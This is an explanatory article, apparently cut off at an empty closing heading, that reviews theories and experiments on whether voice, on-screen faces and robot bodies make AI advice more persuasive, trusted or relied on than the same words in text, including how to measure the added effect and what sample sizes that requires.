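# Voice, faces and robot bodies: do they make AI more persuasive and more trusted than text?

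## What voices, faces and bodies might add to AI influence, and how that is measured

Most people first encountered conversational AI as text on a screen. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of writing how to produce replies. The same models now also produce speech, supply the words for avatars (animated or photorealistic figures on a screen) and run robots. Researchers use the term "modality" for the channel through which an AI communicates, which can be text, voice, a face on a screen or a physical body. They are increasingly studying whether people believe, obey or depend on an AI more when it has a voice, a face or a body than when it only produces text.

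Suppose a person with £5,000 in a current account asks whether to lock the money away for a year at a better interest rate. A chatbot advises them in text to move £4,000 and keep the rest for emergencies. A voice assistant gives the same advice in a warm, unhurried tone, and a robot across the table gives it with a nod and an open hand. If more people move their money after hearing the assistant or sitting with the robot than after reading the chatbot's advice, the voice or body has added to the argument's influence. It could also reduce that influence. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) put a language model inside a persuasive robot. The robot's gestures and voice stood out to participants, but some found it exhausting because they could not interrupt it and it was slow to answer.

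### What counts as influence

Persuasion is a change in a person's attitude or belief that a message or conversation causes. The saver is persuaded if the advice raises their rating of the statement "a fixed-term account would suit me" from 40 to 55 out of 100. Compliance is doing what another party asks, whether or not one's beliefs change. The saver complies by moving the £4,000, perhaps only because refusing a robot in person felt awkward.

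Trust means willingness to rely on an AI when it could be wrong or harmful. Researchers can measure it with a questionnaire ("how trustworthy was the adviser?") or by observing behavior. For example, they can have the AI misquote an interest rate while the bank's own figures are one click away, then count how many people check. The two measures can give different results, since a person may score the AI as highly trustworthy and still look up the rate.

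Emotional reliance is dependence on an AI for emotional support or company to a degree that may harm the user or displace other people. A saver who talks to an AI about money worries every evening, and stops mentioning them to a sister, is becoming emotionally reliant on it. A ten-minute experiment cannot detect this. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tracks it partly by measuring live use of its models and partly by running offline tests on long, deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report on its newer voice models, also includes emotional reliance as a category.

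An AI may change one of these outcomes without changing the others. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 British adults, by text, to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was only 0.05. With so few data points, a true correlation as high as 0.5 would be compatible with that figure, but other results in the paper also suggest that the two effects differ. Of eight strategies, telling the AI to pile up facts changed opinions most but raised signing least. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and they did not have to change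 their minds to act. A warm voice might likewise raise compliance without changing belief, and an experiment that measured only belief would miss the effect.

### Three generations of voice system

"Voice AI" has meant different machines in different years, and the differences bear on how far an AI can respond to a listener's mood.

The oldest design is a cascade, in which one program transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. ChatGPT's original Voice Mode worked this way, with an average delay of 2.8 seconds using GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds using GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). Only text passes between the parts, so, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out, the user's prosody (the pitch, rhythm, loudness, pace and tone of speech, as distinct from its words) cannot affect the language model. For example, the model receives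 the same text whether the user says "fine" flatly or cheerfully. A cascade can still sound warm, because recent speech synthesisers accept instructions about delivery, but it cannot tell from the user's voice how the user is responding to that warmth.

In 2024 OpenAI replaced the chain with a single network, GPT-4o, which took in and produced audio with an average delay of 320 milliseconds. The model could now receive the user's tone of voice. But conversation still went in turns, and a small separate program, the turn detector, had to guess when the user had finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how guessing too early cut the user off, while guessing too late felt sluggish. When the user paused to think, the detector could mistake the pause for the end of a turn.

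A full-duplex voice model listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares it to a telephone call and older systems to a walkie-talkie. The French laboratory Kyutai had a full-duplex model, Moshi, in 2024. OpenAI brought the design to a mass audience with GPT-Live on 8 July 2026 and has since released version 1.1. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt, and it can murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking. The conversation therefore preserves timing (hesitations, interruptions and sudden changes of pace) as well as tone.

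GPT-Live passes hard questions to another model in the background. In the version for outside developers, that is a text model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). A text model can take account of a doubtful tone only if an earlier step has put the doubt into words, so some of what the old chain lost may be lost again when GPT-Live hands over a question.

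A model that receives a speaker's tone may not use it. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) played four open models the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad and whispered. A simple classifier could identify the style from the models' internal activity 82 to 85 per cent of the time. This held even for Whisper, a program built to transcribe speech, so a chain of separate programs may discard information about tone that the first program had picked up. When the researchers asked the three models that could answer questions to describe the tone, they were right only 20 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. One of them labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including laughter.

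Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hear2Act*, tested how this affects decisions. Simulated customers with unspoken preferences answered an assistant's suggestions with phrases like "That could work...", and only their hesitant delivery showed that something was wrong. Two audio models found the best option 14.3 per cent of the time from the transcript alone and 15.1 per cent with the sound added. This rose to 39.6 per cent when the models had to write down whether the customer sounded satisfied before deciding. Both papers used fairly small open models and neither tested GPT-Live, which may well do better. Still, a system that accepts audio does not necessarily adapt its arguments when a listener sounds hesitant.

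OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features like Voice and Dictation. The number who hear ChatGPT reply aloud is probably smaller, because Dictation turns the user's speech into text and need not involve a spoken reply.

### Measuring what the voice adds

The quantity of interest is amplification, the extra effect of the voice over the effect of the same AI in text:

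**amplification = (voice − control) − (text − control)**

Each term is a group's average on the outcome, and people are randomly assigned to the groups. Suppose that after the savings advice people rate the fixed-term account at 62 on average if they heard it, 59 if they read it, and 54 if they chatted with the AI about something else. The voice had an effect of 8 points and the text an effect of 5, so amplification is 3. An experiment with only the voice group and the control group would find the 8-point effect but couldn't show how much the voice added to it. Text might also have an effect of 8, in which case the voice adds nothing, or an effect of 2, in which case the voice adds 6.

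In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked about politics by phone with AI agents that had either a male or a female voice. Comparing those voices can show whether a speaker's apparent gender matters. Even with a sample this large, though, the comparison can't show how much speech adds to text, because every agent spoke.

When voice and text share one control group, the control average cancels out, so the difference between their effects is the voice average minus the text average. The control group is still useful because it shows whether either version changed people's views and helps detect artefacts of the scoring. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a claim from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for the claim if the rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise, and the researchers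 counted movement in the AI's direction as persuasion. Extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle when people answer a second time, so this score could be above zero without any persuasion. A control conversation, for example about whether dogs are better than cats, measures this drift so that the researchers can subtract it.

People say more when they talk than when they type. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), spoken exchanges had more messages and more words than typed ones. One spoken debate ran to 762 words, nearly twice the length of its typed counterpart. A live comparison of the same AI in voice and text therefore mixes the effect of sound with the effect of a longer and different conversation. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of sound has to keep the words the same. Letting the words vary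 makes more sense for learning how a real product affects people, but the result should not then count as evidence about tone of voice.

### How many people it takes

Studies report results on different scales, so researchers often convert them into standardized effect sizes. A standardized effect size is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, one point is a standardized effect of 0.04. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open attempt by an AI to change people's minds about a universal basic income had an effect of 0.36, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Some papers instead divide by the standard deviation of people's *changes* between two ratings, which is usually smaller, so the same shift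 in opinion looks bigger.

Differences between formats are smaller than the effect of having a persuasive conversation at all. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a back-and-forth with an AI was more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message, by 2.9 percentage points with one model and 3.6 with another. If conversation adds about three points, a voice might plausibly add one more.

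To detect a one-point difference, an experimenter first chooses the power of the study, meaning the probability that it yields a statistically significant result if the difference is real. The usual choice is 80 per cent, with the conventional 5 per cent threshold for significance. The number of people needed in each group is then

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²**

where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. With a standard deviation of 25 and a difference of 1, that is 2 × 7.85 × 625, or about 9,800 people per group.

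A pre-test reduces the number of participants a study needs. If participants rate the same statement before the conversation, the analysis can remove the part of the spread in final ratings that the first rating predicts. With a correlation *r* between the two ratings, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². At *r* = 0.9 this factor is 0.19, which reduces 9,800 participants to about 1,900. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an analysis of 16,088 conversations, adjusts for prior attitudes in this way.

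| True difference | Standardized effect | People per group, no pre-test | With a pre-test correlating 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.04 | 9,800 | 1,900 |
| 3 points | 0.12 | 1,100 | 210 |
| 5 points | 0.20 | 390 | 75 |

The reduction in sample size depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.5, the one-point study still needs about 7,400 people per group. If voice and text each have their own control group, every figure in the table doubles, because the comparison then uses four noisy averages instead of two. Differences in compliance are even harder to detect. Nobody can sign a petition before hearing about it, so there is often no pre-test, and a yes-or-no outcome near 50 per cent has a standard deviation of 50 points. Detecting a one-point difference in signing therefore takes around 39,000 people per group.

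Few voice studies come near these sample sizes. Moore and colleagues had 32 people in their standard text group and 24 in their audio group. Each group moved significantly more than the control group, which is good evidence that AI can persuade in either form. But with the spread assumed above, a comparison of text and audio would reliably detect only a gap of about 19 points or more, or 8 with a strong pre-test. A study this small could easily miss a real difference and report "no significant difference". The audio participants could also read a transcript as they listened, which made the two conditions more alike.

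When a small study does find a difference, its estimate is likely to be too large. Suppose the voice truly adds one point and an experimenter puts 100 people in each group, without a pre-test. The estimate has to reach about 7 points in either direction to count as significant, so any significant result will be at least seven times too large. Only about 6 per cent of such experiments will produce a significant result, and roughly one in five of those results will wrongly show text to be more persuasive than voice. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones, so the published effects of small experiments are likely to be exaggerated even when every experiment was honestly run.

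## Why a human-like presence might persuade, and why it might not

In *Computers are social actors*, Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) argued that people apply to computers the rules they learned for dealing with one another. This is the best-known theory of why people respond socially to machines, and it rests partly on an experiment with ten people per group, which Heyselaar (2023) describes in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A computer that had no voice or face and never called itself "I" taught Stanford undergraduates twenty facts about American culture, gave them a twelve-question test and then praised its own teaching. The students rated its performance, some on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 on the other one. People tend to rate someone more kindly when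 that person asks for the rating, and the students treated the computer the same way.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass turned results like this into a general claim, "media equals real life", in *The Media Equation* (1996). They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially, so people respond socially to anything that gives off social signals. Other experiments found that people applied gender stereotypes to computers and favored computers on their own team. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that people did so even while denying that a computer deserved social treatment.

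It is awkward to turn down a person who has just given you advice. If a spoken voice triggers the same awkwardness, more savers should move their £4,000 when an AI suggests it aloud than when it suggests it in text. The effect should also appear in experts and in people who know they are talking to a machine, because the theory treats the reaction as automatic. But voice need not beat text for the theory to hold. The students were polite to a computer that only displayed words, and if words alone trigger the whole reaction, a voice would add nothing. A later version of the theory by Lombard and Xu, "Media Are Social Actors", distinguishes primary from secondary cues and allows for deliberate as well as mindless anthropomorphism.

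### The failed replication

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people from Radboud University's participant pool in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. In the original experiment, students had also given more uniform answers when they responded on the computer that taught them, which Nass's team took as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar did not find that difference either.

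Heyselaar concludes that people treat a machine as a social actor only while machines of that kind are new to them. The students of the early 1990s used computers for email and word processing, and a computer that congratulated itself was new to them. In a review of looser replications, Heyselaar notes social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005, to Alexa and to a lost robot in 2016, but none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Novelty explains this pattern fairly well, but apart from the 2021 robots, the pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that voices and bodies, but not text, produce social responses.

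The politeness effect may have faded over thirty years, or it may have been exaggerated, or absent, from the start. With ten people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to count as significant, and the original one was roughly 1.6. Heyselaar's data can't distinguish between these explanations. There could also still be a modest effect today, since the result is compatible with a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations in the polite direction. Heyselaar adds that participants may have assumed the two computers shared data through the cloud and been polite to both, and that politeness is only one of the many social responses in the theory.

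Researchers disagree about what follows for current AI. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts the failed replication but expects, without testing this, that the theory will hold for language models because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. *One size fits all?* (2026) agrees with Heyselaar. On a task that measures small acts of consideration between people, its participants were less considerate to robots than people are to each other, even after the researchers adapted the task. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 1,530 American adults a simulated language model that answered in text or in text and speech. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, consistently anthropomorphized it less than older groups did. Familiarity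 could explain this, though generations differ in many other ways.

If people's reaction to AI is really mindless, labelling it as AI should not change that reaction. This matters for any AI that has to identify itself as one. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. However, in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn found that when 801 people shared good news with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a human, the partner's style of response affected their feelings but its supposed identity did not. Feeling good after a conversation may depend less on believing the partner is human than feeling close to them does.

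### Who sees a person in the machine

Social presence, the sense of being with another social being, is one proposed explanation for how a voice or face affects people. The idea is that these cues make the AI feel present, and people then trust it more, much as they would someone in the room. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) adds that telling people they are dealing with an AI does not remove the cues, though it may change how people interpret them. If social presence explains the effect, a voice that does not increase social presence should not increase persuasion either, and an experimenter can check this by measuring both.

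In *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, Lee and Nass (2004) tested whether several synthetic voices persuade more than one. Forty people heard five positive reviews of a book, either in five different voices or all in one. Those who heard five voices liked the book more, expected the public to like it more and felt more strongly that the speakers were present. This feeling of presence statistically accounted for the other effects. With only twenty people per group, the size of the effects is very uncertain, and no one read the reviews as text for comparison.

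Text can also create social presence. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of chatbots that wrote in a conversational, human style. It again found that this style increased social presence, although the effects were generally smaller than in the original study. A voice therefore has to add to the presence that a friendly chatbot already creates through text.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out to explain why people anthropomorphize some things more than others in *On seeing human* (2007). They proposed three causes:

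- how readily a person's knowledge of human beings comes to mind and seems to apply
- how much the person wants to understand and predict the thing in front of them
- how much the person lacks social connection

A voice or a face plausibly works through the first of these, by bringing people to mind. The other two concern the user. A saver who lives alone and doesn't know how the assistant arrives at its advice should see more of a person in it than a sociable software engineer does. By extension, the same voice should affect some users more than others, with the largest effects among lonely users, and an average over everyone could hide that. The theory explains only anthropomorphism, so the claim that seeing a person in the machine makes the saver follow its advice needs separate evidence.

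### What a voice does for a human speaker

The most careful experiments on human voices concern job applicants. In *The Sound of Intellect*, Schroeder and Epley (2015) filmed 18 business students explaining why their favorite employer should hire them. In the first experiment, 162 museum visitors watched one of the videos, heard its soundtrack or read a transcript. On a scale from −5 to 5, listeners rated the candidate's intellect at 0.91 on average and readers rated it at −0.70, a standardized effect of 0.60. Listeners also said they were more likely to hire the candidate, with an average rating of 4.34 out of 10, compared with 3.06 for readers.

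The gap might have arisen because transcribed speech reads badly, so in a second experiment, with 218 visitors, some people read pitches that the candidates had composed in writing. These did no better than the transcripts. Listeners rated the candidates' intellect at 1.12, compared with 0.35 for transcripts and 0.31 for written pitches, so voice still had an advantage, though half as large as before. Schroeder and Epley then had other people read the written pitches aloud. Intellect ratings rose by 0.44 standard deviations with trained actors and by 0.45 with museum visitors. Professional recruiters also preferred candidates they heard. The business students had not expected their voices to make a difference, and a separate group of 40 job seekers thought they would do better in writing.

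Schroeder and Epley argue that the rises, falls and pauses of speech let a listener hear thinking as it happens. In their related experiments, a speech's author seemed less thoughtful when actors read it with "little feeling or life" than when they spoke as if the words were their own, and variation in pitch accounted for most of the effect. If they are right, a flat synthetic voice should have little advantage over text, and an expressive one should have more.

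Seeing the candidates as well as hearing them made almost no difference to the ratings. Viewers rated intellect at 1.09 and hiring at 4.46, close to the listeners' ratings. But with about 54 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage for video of a third of a standard deviation.

These effects may not carry over directly to AI, because the evaluators knew that a human had made each pitch and were judging that person. People can also think well of a speaker without being persuaded, as when a saver finds an adviser bright but leaves the money where it is. The closest evidence on machines comes from Schroeder and Epley's *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (2016), in which people were more likely to think a human had written a text when they heard an actor read it than when they read it themselves, whether a person or a computer had written it. Evidence on persuasion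 is thinner. Schroeder later studied spoken political opinions with Michael Kardas and Epley. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*, Schroeder described one study's evidence that the medium affects persuasiveness as "preliminary."

### Why a voice or body might backfire

Friestad and Wright's Persuasion Knowledge Model describes how people draw on what they know about the topic, the persuader and persuasive tactics to decide how to respond. People learn what selling sounds like, so a warm, unhurried voice may remind them of past sales calls. If so, a voice should make an AI more persuasive when it has no apparent motive and less persuasive when it is plainly selling something. Friestad and Wright developed the model before generative AI, with human persuaders in mind.

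Psychological reactance is resistance to felt pressure: people who sense a threat to their freedom to choose may refuse in order to reassert it. A robot that leans forward and waits for an answer is harder to ignore than a chatbot's message, so it may provoke more reactance. Unlike most of the other mechanisms here, reactance can reverse a message's effect. If it is strong enough, people who heard the advice will be less willing to open the account than the control group.

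Some people may also trust a machine because it seems to have no feelings or favorites and to earn no commission. A human-like voice would weaken that trust. The effect would be largest for questions with a calculable answer, such as which account pays more interest, and very small for personal ones, such as whether to forgive a brother. An experimenter could test this by giving both kinds of advice in text and in a human-like voice.

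The uncanny valley is a dip in liking for artificial figures that look almost, but not quite, human, so a cartoon avatar could do better than a nearly photorealistic one. The dip may depend on age. *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness* (2025) cites work by Tu and colleagues in which young adults showed the dip, but older adults liked artificial faces more as they became more human-like. It also cites a 2017 study by Balas and Pacella in which young adults trusted artificial faces less than real ones, perhaps because the artificial faces seemed to belong to an out-group. Even if an artificial face is less effective than a human one, it could still be more effective than text with no face, which is usually the alternative.

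Listeners can't go back over a difficult passage as easily as readers can. Someone who loses track of a spoken interest calculation has to interrupt or let it go. According to two standard theories of persuasion, the Elaboration Likelihood Model and the Heuristic-Systematic Model, people weigh arguments when they are able and motivated to, and otherwise rely on shortcuts such as how expert or attractive the speaker seems. Speech should therefore weaken a good but complicated argument, and a charming delivery may rescue a poor one, though attitudes formed through shortcuts tend to fade sooner. Broadly in line with this, Chaiken and Eagly found that which medium persuaded better among human communicators depended on how difficult the message was.

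The slow pace of speech is a particular problem for AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers limited it to about 51 words and added a delay of about 92 seconds, to match elite human debaters, its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points and it did no better than coached debaters. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to speak at an ordinary 150 words a minute. A voice assistant that keeps its replies short enough for comfortable conversation probably leaves out some of the facts that make text AI persuasive. The loss might be smaller than 4.2 points, since a voice assistant answers without the long delay, but it could still outweigh any persuasiveness the voice adds.

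### A model for agents that write their own lines

Most of these theories take the persuader's behavior as given. That suited research in which experimenters scripted a robot or controlled it from the next room, but a generative system generates its own responses during the conversation. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) proposes a Knowledge-based Persuasion Model for such chatbots, avatars and robots. In this model, the agent's knowledge shapes its behavior, which shapes the user's opinions of the message and of the agent. Together, those opinions determine whether the user's feelings, knowledge or actions change. The agent's knowledge covers itself (its role and personality), the user, and the context, which includes the topic and the physical surroundings.

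An agent with a microphone or camera can pick up cues about the user's mood, and it can deliver its message partly through vocal tone and gesture. Its physical form is also part of the context. This implies that a voice system that can use what it hears should be more persuasive than one that only sounds pleasant. Current models may not do this well, since the open models that Koduru and colleagues tested were poor at describing a speaker's tone.

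The first test of the model involved 113 people and a text chatbot running on GPT-4. Participants divided resources between options in fitness, nutrition and investment, talked with the chatbot, and could then change their allocation. They moved more resources towards the chatbot's recommendation when it had been given information about them or about the options, mainly because this improved their opinion of the chatbot and then of its message. An assertive, extraverted personality made no significant difference, though the study had limited power to detect one. The researchers left out the model's middle step, the agent's behavior, because they had no reliable way to measure it. Tone and gesture are part of that step, so the test provides no evidence about them. The model also doesn't predict whether a given voice or body will help or hurt persuasion.

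The other theories imply a direction for the effect, though some of the predictions below for faces and robots extend ideas first developed for something else. Each cell gives the modality's predicted effect relative to the same words in text.

| Theory | Voice | Face on a screen | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers are social actors | More influence, unless text already triggers the full response | More, as cues add up | Most, at least while robots are new |
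| Social presence | More, if the AI feels present | More, on the same condition | Most, because it shares the room |
| Three-factor theory | More, especially for lonely users | Same pattern | Same pattern |
| Voice as a sign of thought | More, if intonation is lively | Little beyond the voice | Little beyond the voice |
| Persuasion knowledge | Less, if it sounds like selling | Less, if it looks like a salesperson | Less, if its purpose is obviously to sell |
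| Reactance | Less, if the tone is insistent | Less, if it seems to demand an answer | Least, and possibly a reversal |
| Machine objectivity | Less for factual advice | Less for factual advice | Less, if the robot seems human |
| Uncanny valley | No clear prediction | Less, if nearly human | Less, if nearly human |
| Load of speech | Less for difficult messages | Less, unless text is also on screen | Less for difficult messages |

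## Experiments that give the same message in speech and in text

The theories disagree about whether a voice should help an AI persuade. The most direct test is to have an AI give everyone the same message, with people randomly assigned to hear it or read it. In *Is voice really persuasive?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022) did this with a cooking task. In June and July 2020, Dutch adults asked a virtual assistant for a dinner recipe. They chose a beef, chicken or vegetarian pasta dish, and the assistant listed eleven ingredients, five of them by brand name. One group typed and read. Another spoke and listened to "Xander", a synthetic voice that sounds like a young man and is available in the Chrome browser. A third group did the same but also saw a transcript of the conversation on the screen.

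The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They thought a voice might lower people's persuasion knowledge, meaning their awareness that the assistant was trying to sell them something. The voice could make the assistant seem more human, so that people took its motives to be friendly, or it could take so much mental effort to process that people had little attention left to notice the advertising. The researchers expected lower awareness to make people feel warmer about the brands.

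| Average (scales run from 1 to 7 unless stated) | Text (203 people) | Voice with transcript (134) | Voice only (113) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness of the assistant | 4.20 | 3.84 | 3.59 |
| Mental effort | 3.11 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Awareness of persuasion | 4.55 | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| Brands recognized afterwards, out of 5 | 2.36 | 2.66 | 1.61 |
| Attitude to the brands | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.84 |
| Intention to buy | 4.19 | 4.30 | 4.21 |

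Neither route worked as expected. People rated the text assistant as the most human-like, perhaps because they could imagine a person behind the typed words, while Xander's synthetic speech reminded them of a machine. How human-like the assistant seemed did not affect persuasion knowledge.

Voice seemed to take slightly more effort, but the difference was significant in only some analyses. The researchers had expected people who reported more effort to be less likely to notice the persuasion attempt, but they were more likely to notice it. The effect through effort was also tiny, changing attitudes to the brands by about 0.01 points out of 7. According to the abstract, voice can increase persuasion knowledge by being more demanding. That is true of this one effect, but the voice-only group had the lowest average awareness of the persuasion attempt among the three groups.

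Showing a transcript did not reduce the effort. Ischen and colleagues infer that the extra effort came more from speaking to the assistant than from listening to it. Their voice conditions therefore changed how the user communicated as well as how the AI did, as most real voice products do.

Attitudes to the brands and intention to buy were about the same in all three groups. *Persuasive agents*, Ischen's doctoral thesis (2022), concludes that voice and text agents were similarly persuasive, and that text had an advantage only for memory. People who only heard the eleven ingredients recognized fewer of the brands than people who read them, while those who heard them with a transcript recognized the most. The experiment's abstract also says that text seemed more human, which improved attitudes and buying intentions. In the statistical model, this effect raised text's scores by about 0.3 points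 on each outcome, but other, unexplained differences in favor of voice offset much of the gain. People who like an assistant may simply rate both it and its brands generously, in which case making it seem more human would not make them more likely to buy.

A modest effect is still possible despite these similar averages. Judging by the spread of people's answers, the true difference in buying intention between voice and text could be about 0.3 points in either direction, equivalent to 5 points on a 100-point scale. In the political experiments, a conversational format added less than that to the effect of a written message.

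The groups were also no longer fully random by the time of the analysis. The researchers excluded 398 people who spent less than 15 seconds with the assistant or couldn't recall its recommendation, and the uneven group sizes suggest that many more people dropped out of the voice conditions. Those who remained in the voice-only group were less familiar with virtual assistants than those in the text group (averages of 3.57 and 4.56). Ischen and colleagues adjusted for this but could not adjust for differences they had not measured. If the people who struggled most with the voice assistant are missing, the results probably make it look better than it was.

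### Whether people believe what they hear

Voice does better in experiments about factual answers. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz told people in Germany that they would see or hear results from a new service called Yoursearch. Some read six short answers in the style of a search engine. Others heard the same answers from what they believed was a smart speaker. The researchers had made the audio with an Amazon Alexa tool. Three of the answers contained errors, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one.

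Listeners found the answers slightly more credible than readers did. Among 399 people, the average rating was 5.66 for listeners and 5.44 for readers. When Gaiser and Utz repeated the experiment with another 398 people, the averages were 5.75 and 5.54. Both differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation, or between three and four points on a 100-point scale.

| Average credibility (1 to 7) | Read | Heard |
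|---|---|---|
| First experiment, accurate answers | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| First experiment, false answers | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Second experiment, accurate answers | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Second experiment, false answers | 5.24 | 5.56 |

In the first experiment the voice did nothing for accurate answers, so its whole advantage came from the false ones. The second experiment was similar. Listening seems to have made people less sensitive to errors, which is a different problem from making them more trusting in general. (Readers were hardly vigilant either, since they gave the false answers more than 5 out of 7.)

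Utz offers two explanations. The first is that people in conversation usually assume that what they hear is true and don't ask for sources. The second is that speech is harder to check because listeners can't reread it. The second explanation fits the table better. If people just trusted a speaking machine more, they should have rated its accurate answers higher too. However, Gaiser and Utz did not measure either process.

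They also varied whether an answer named a reputable source, a less reputable one or none. In both experiments, listeners found an answer with no source as credible as one from a reputable source. Readers rated unsourced answers as less credible in the first experiment but barely did so in the second, so it is unclear whether voice and text differ here. The question matters for real smart speakers because, in earlier research cited by Gaiser and Utz, most of Alexa's answers had no identifiable source.

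The main weakness of these experiments is that they changed the label along with the medium. People are used to comparing several results from a search engine, and may be wary of a single snippet for that reason rather than because they are reading it. A better-controlled version would describe Yoursearch to everyone as the same assistant.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested whether adding a voice to written answers changes how people judge them. Its 2,165 American participants clicked through twenty ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and a simulated language model gave fixed answers. Everyone could read the answers, and some participants also heard them in a synthetic Google voice. Those who heard the voice thought the system was more human-like and its answers more accurate. The effect on perceived accuracy was stronger for health questions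 and weaker for questions about medication and careers. Since everyone could reread the answers, being unable to do so cannot explain this result.

Yet the voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. About a thousand people heard the voice and about a thousand did not, enough to reliably detect a difference in overall trustworthiness of around 0.12 standard deviations, so this null result is more informative than most in the field. People who saw the system as more human-like trusted it more, but adding a voice made it seem more human-like without making it seem more trustworthy, so that correlation may not be causal. Neither of these experiments let people check an answer, so neither shows whether they actually would.

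Some of this may have little to do with AI. In research described in the University of Chicago's *All research*, which involved no AI speaker, people who heard about a fairly new technology thought its benefits outweighed its risks by a wider margin than people who read about it. If hearing a claim makes it seem better whoever the speaker is, a radio broadcast would have that advantage over text too.

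### Telling an AI about oneself

An AI can also collect information about its users in conversation, and such information made Vonschallen and colleagues' chatbot more persuasive. So it matters whether people tell more to an AI that talks than to one that writes.

Iglesias and Packard (2023), in *Text vs. Voice*, asked 251 people to imagine setting up an account with an online grocer. An AI assistant greeted them, either in writing or in the voice of Google Translate, and said it would need to ask a few questions. People rated their willingness to share personal information on a seven-point scale, and the average was 4.21 with text and 3.78 with voice.

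In the second experiment, 205 students imagined an assistant asking personal questions before a medical appointment. When they believed the assistant was an AI, they were more willing to answer in text (an average of 5.75) than in voice (4.50). When they believed it was a human, they were more willing to answer in voice (5.81) than in text (4.86). Adjusting for embarrassment did not change these results.

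Iglesias and Packard argue that people see text as natural for machines and speech as natural for humans, and open up more when the medium suits the speaker. In a third experiment, with 129 students, people rated texting as more natural for an AI than for a human, and those who rated it as more natural were more willing to share. But everyone in that experiment read text, so it can't show why the AI's voice put people off in the other two experiments.

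A simpler explanation is that the AI's voice was unpleasant. The human assistant spoke with an actress's voice and the AI with Google Translate's, which Iglesias and Packard describe as moderately machine-like. Playing everyone the same recording and telling half of them it was an AI would separate the effect of the speaker's identity from the effect of sound quality. The experiments also measured only what people said they would do after a greeting of two or three sentences, and nobody actually disclosed anything to the assistant.

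*Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compares 252 interviews that an AI conducted by voice, by text or in whichever of the two the person chose at each point. Spoken answers contained 236 per cent more words than typed ones but only 28 per cent more themes, so much of the extra speech elaborated on points that people who typed made briefly. All three groups gave similar ratings for how easy the interview was, how empathetic the AI seemed and how willing they were to open up. When asked which they would rather use, 55 per cent chose text, for comfort and privacy.

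Unless Valli assigned people to the groups at random, some of the difference in length could come from who was in each group. Valli also has a commercial interest in the results as head of research at Glaut, whose platform hosted the interviews. In *Static Online Surveys vs AI-Moderated Interviews*, Valli describes a separate study of 1,003 people in which speaking also deepened the answers.

These results can be reconciled with Iglesias and Packard's. People may dislike the idea of talking to a machine about themselves but, once they start, say much more than they would have typed. Speech takes less effort per word than typing, and a speaker cannot delete a sentence before the AI receives it. A preference for text therefore does little to protect people from revealing more if they end up using voice.

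### Why the results conflict

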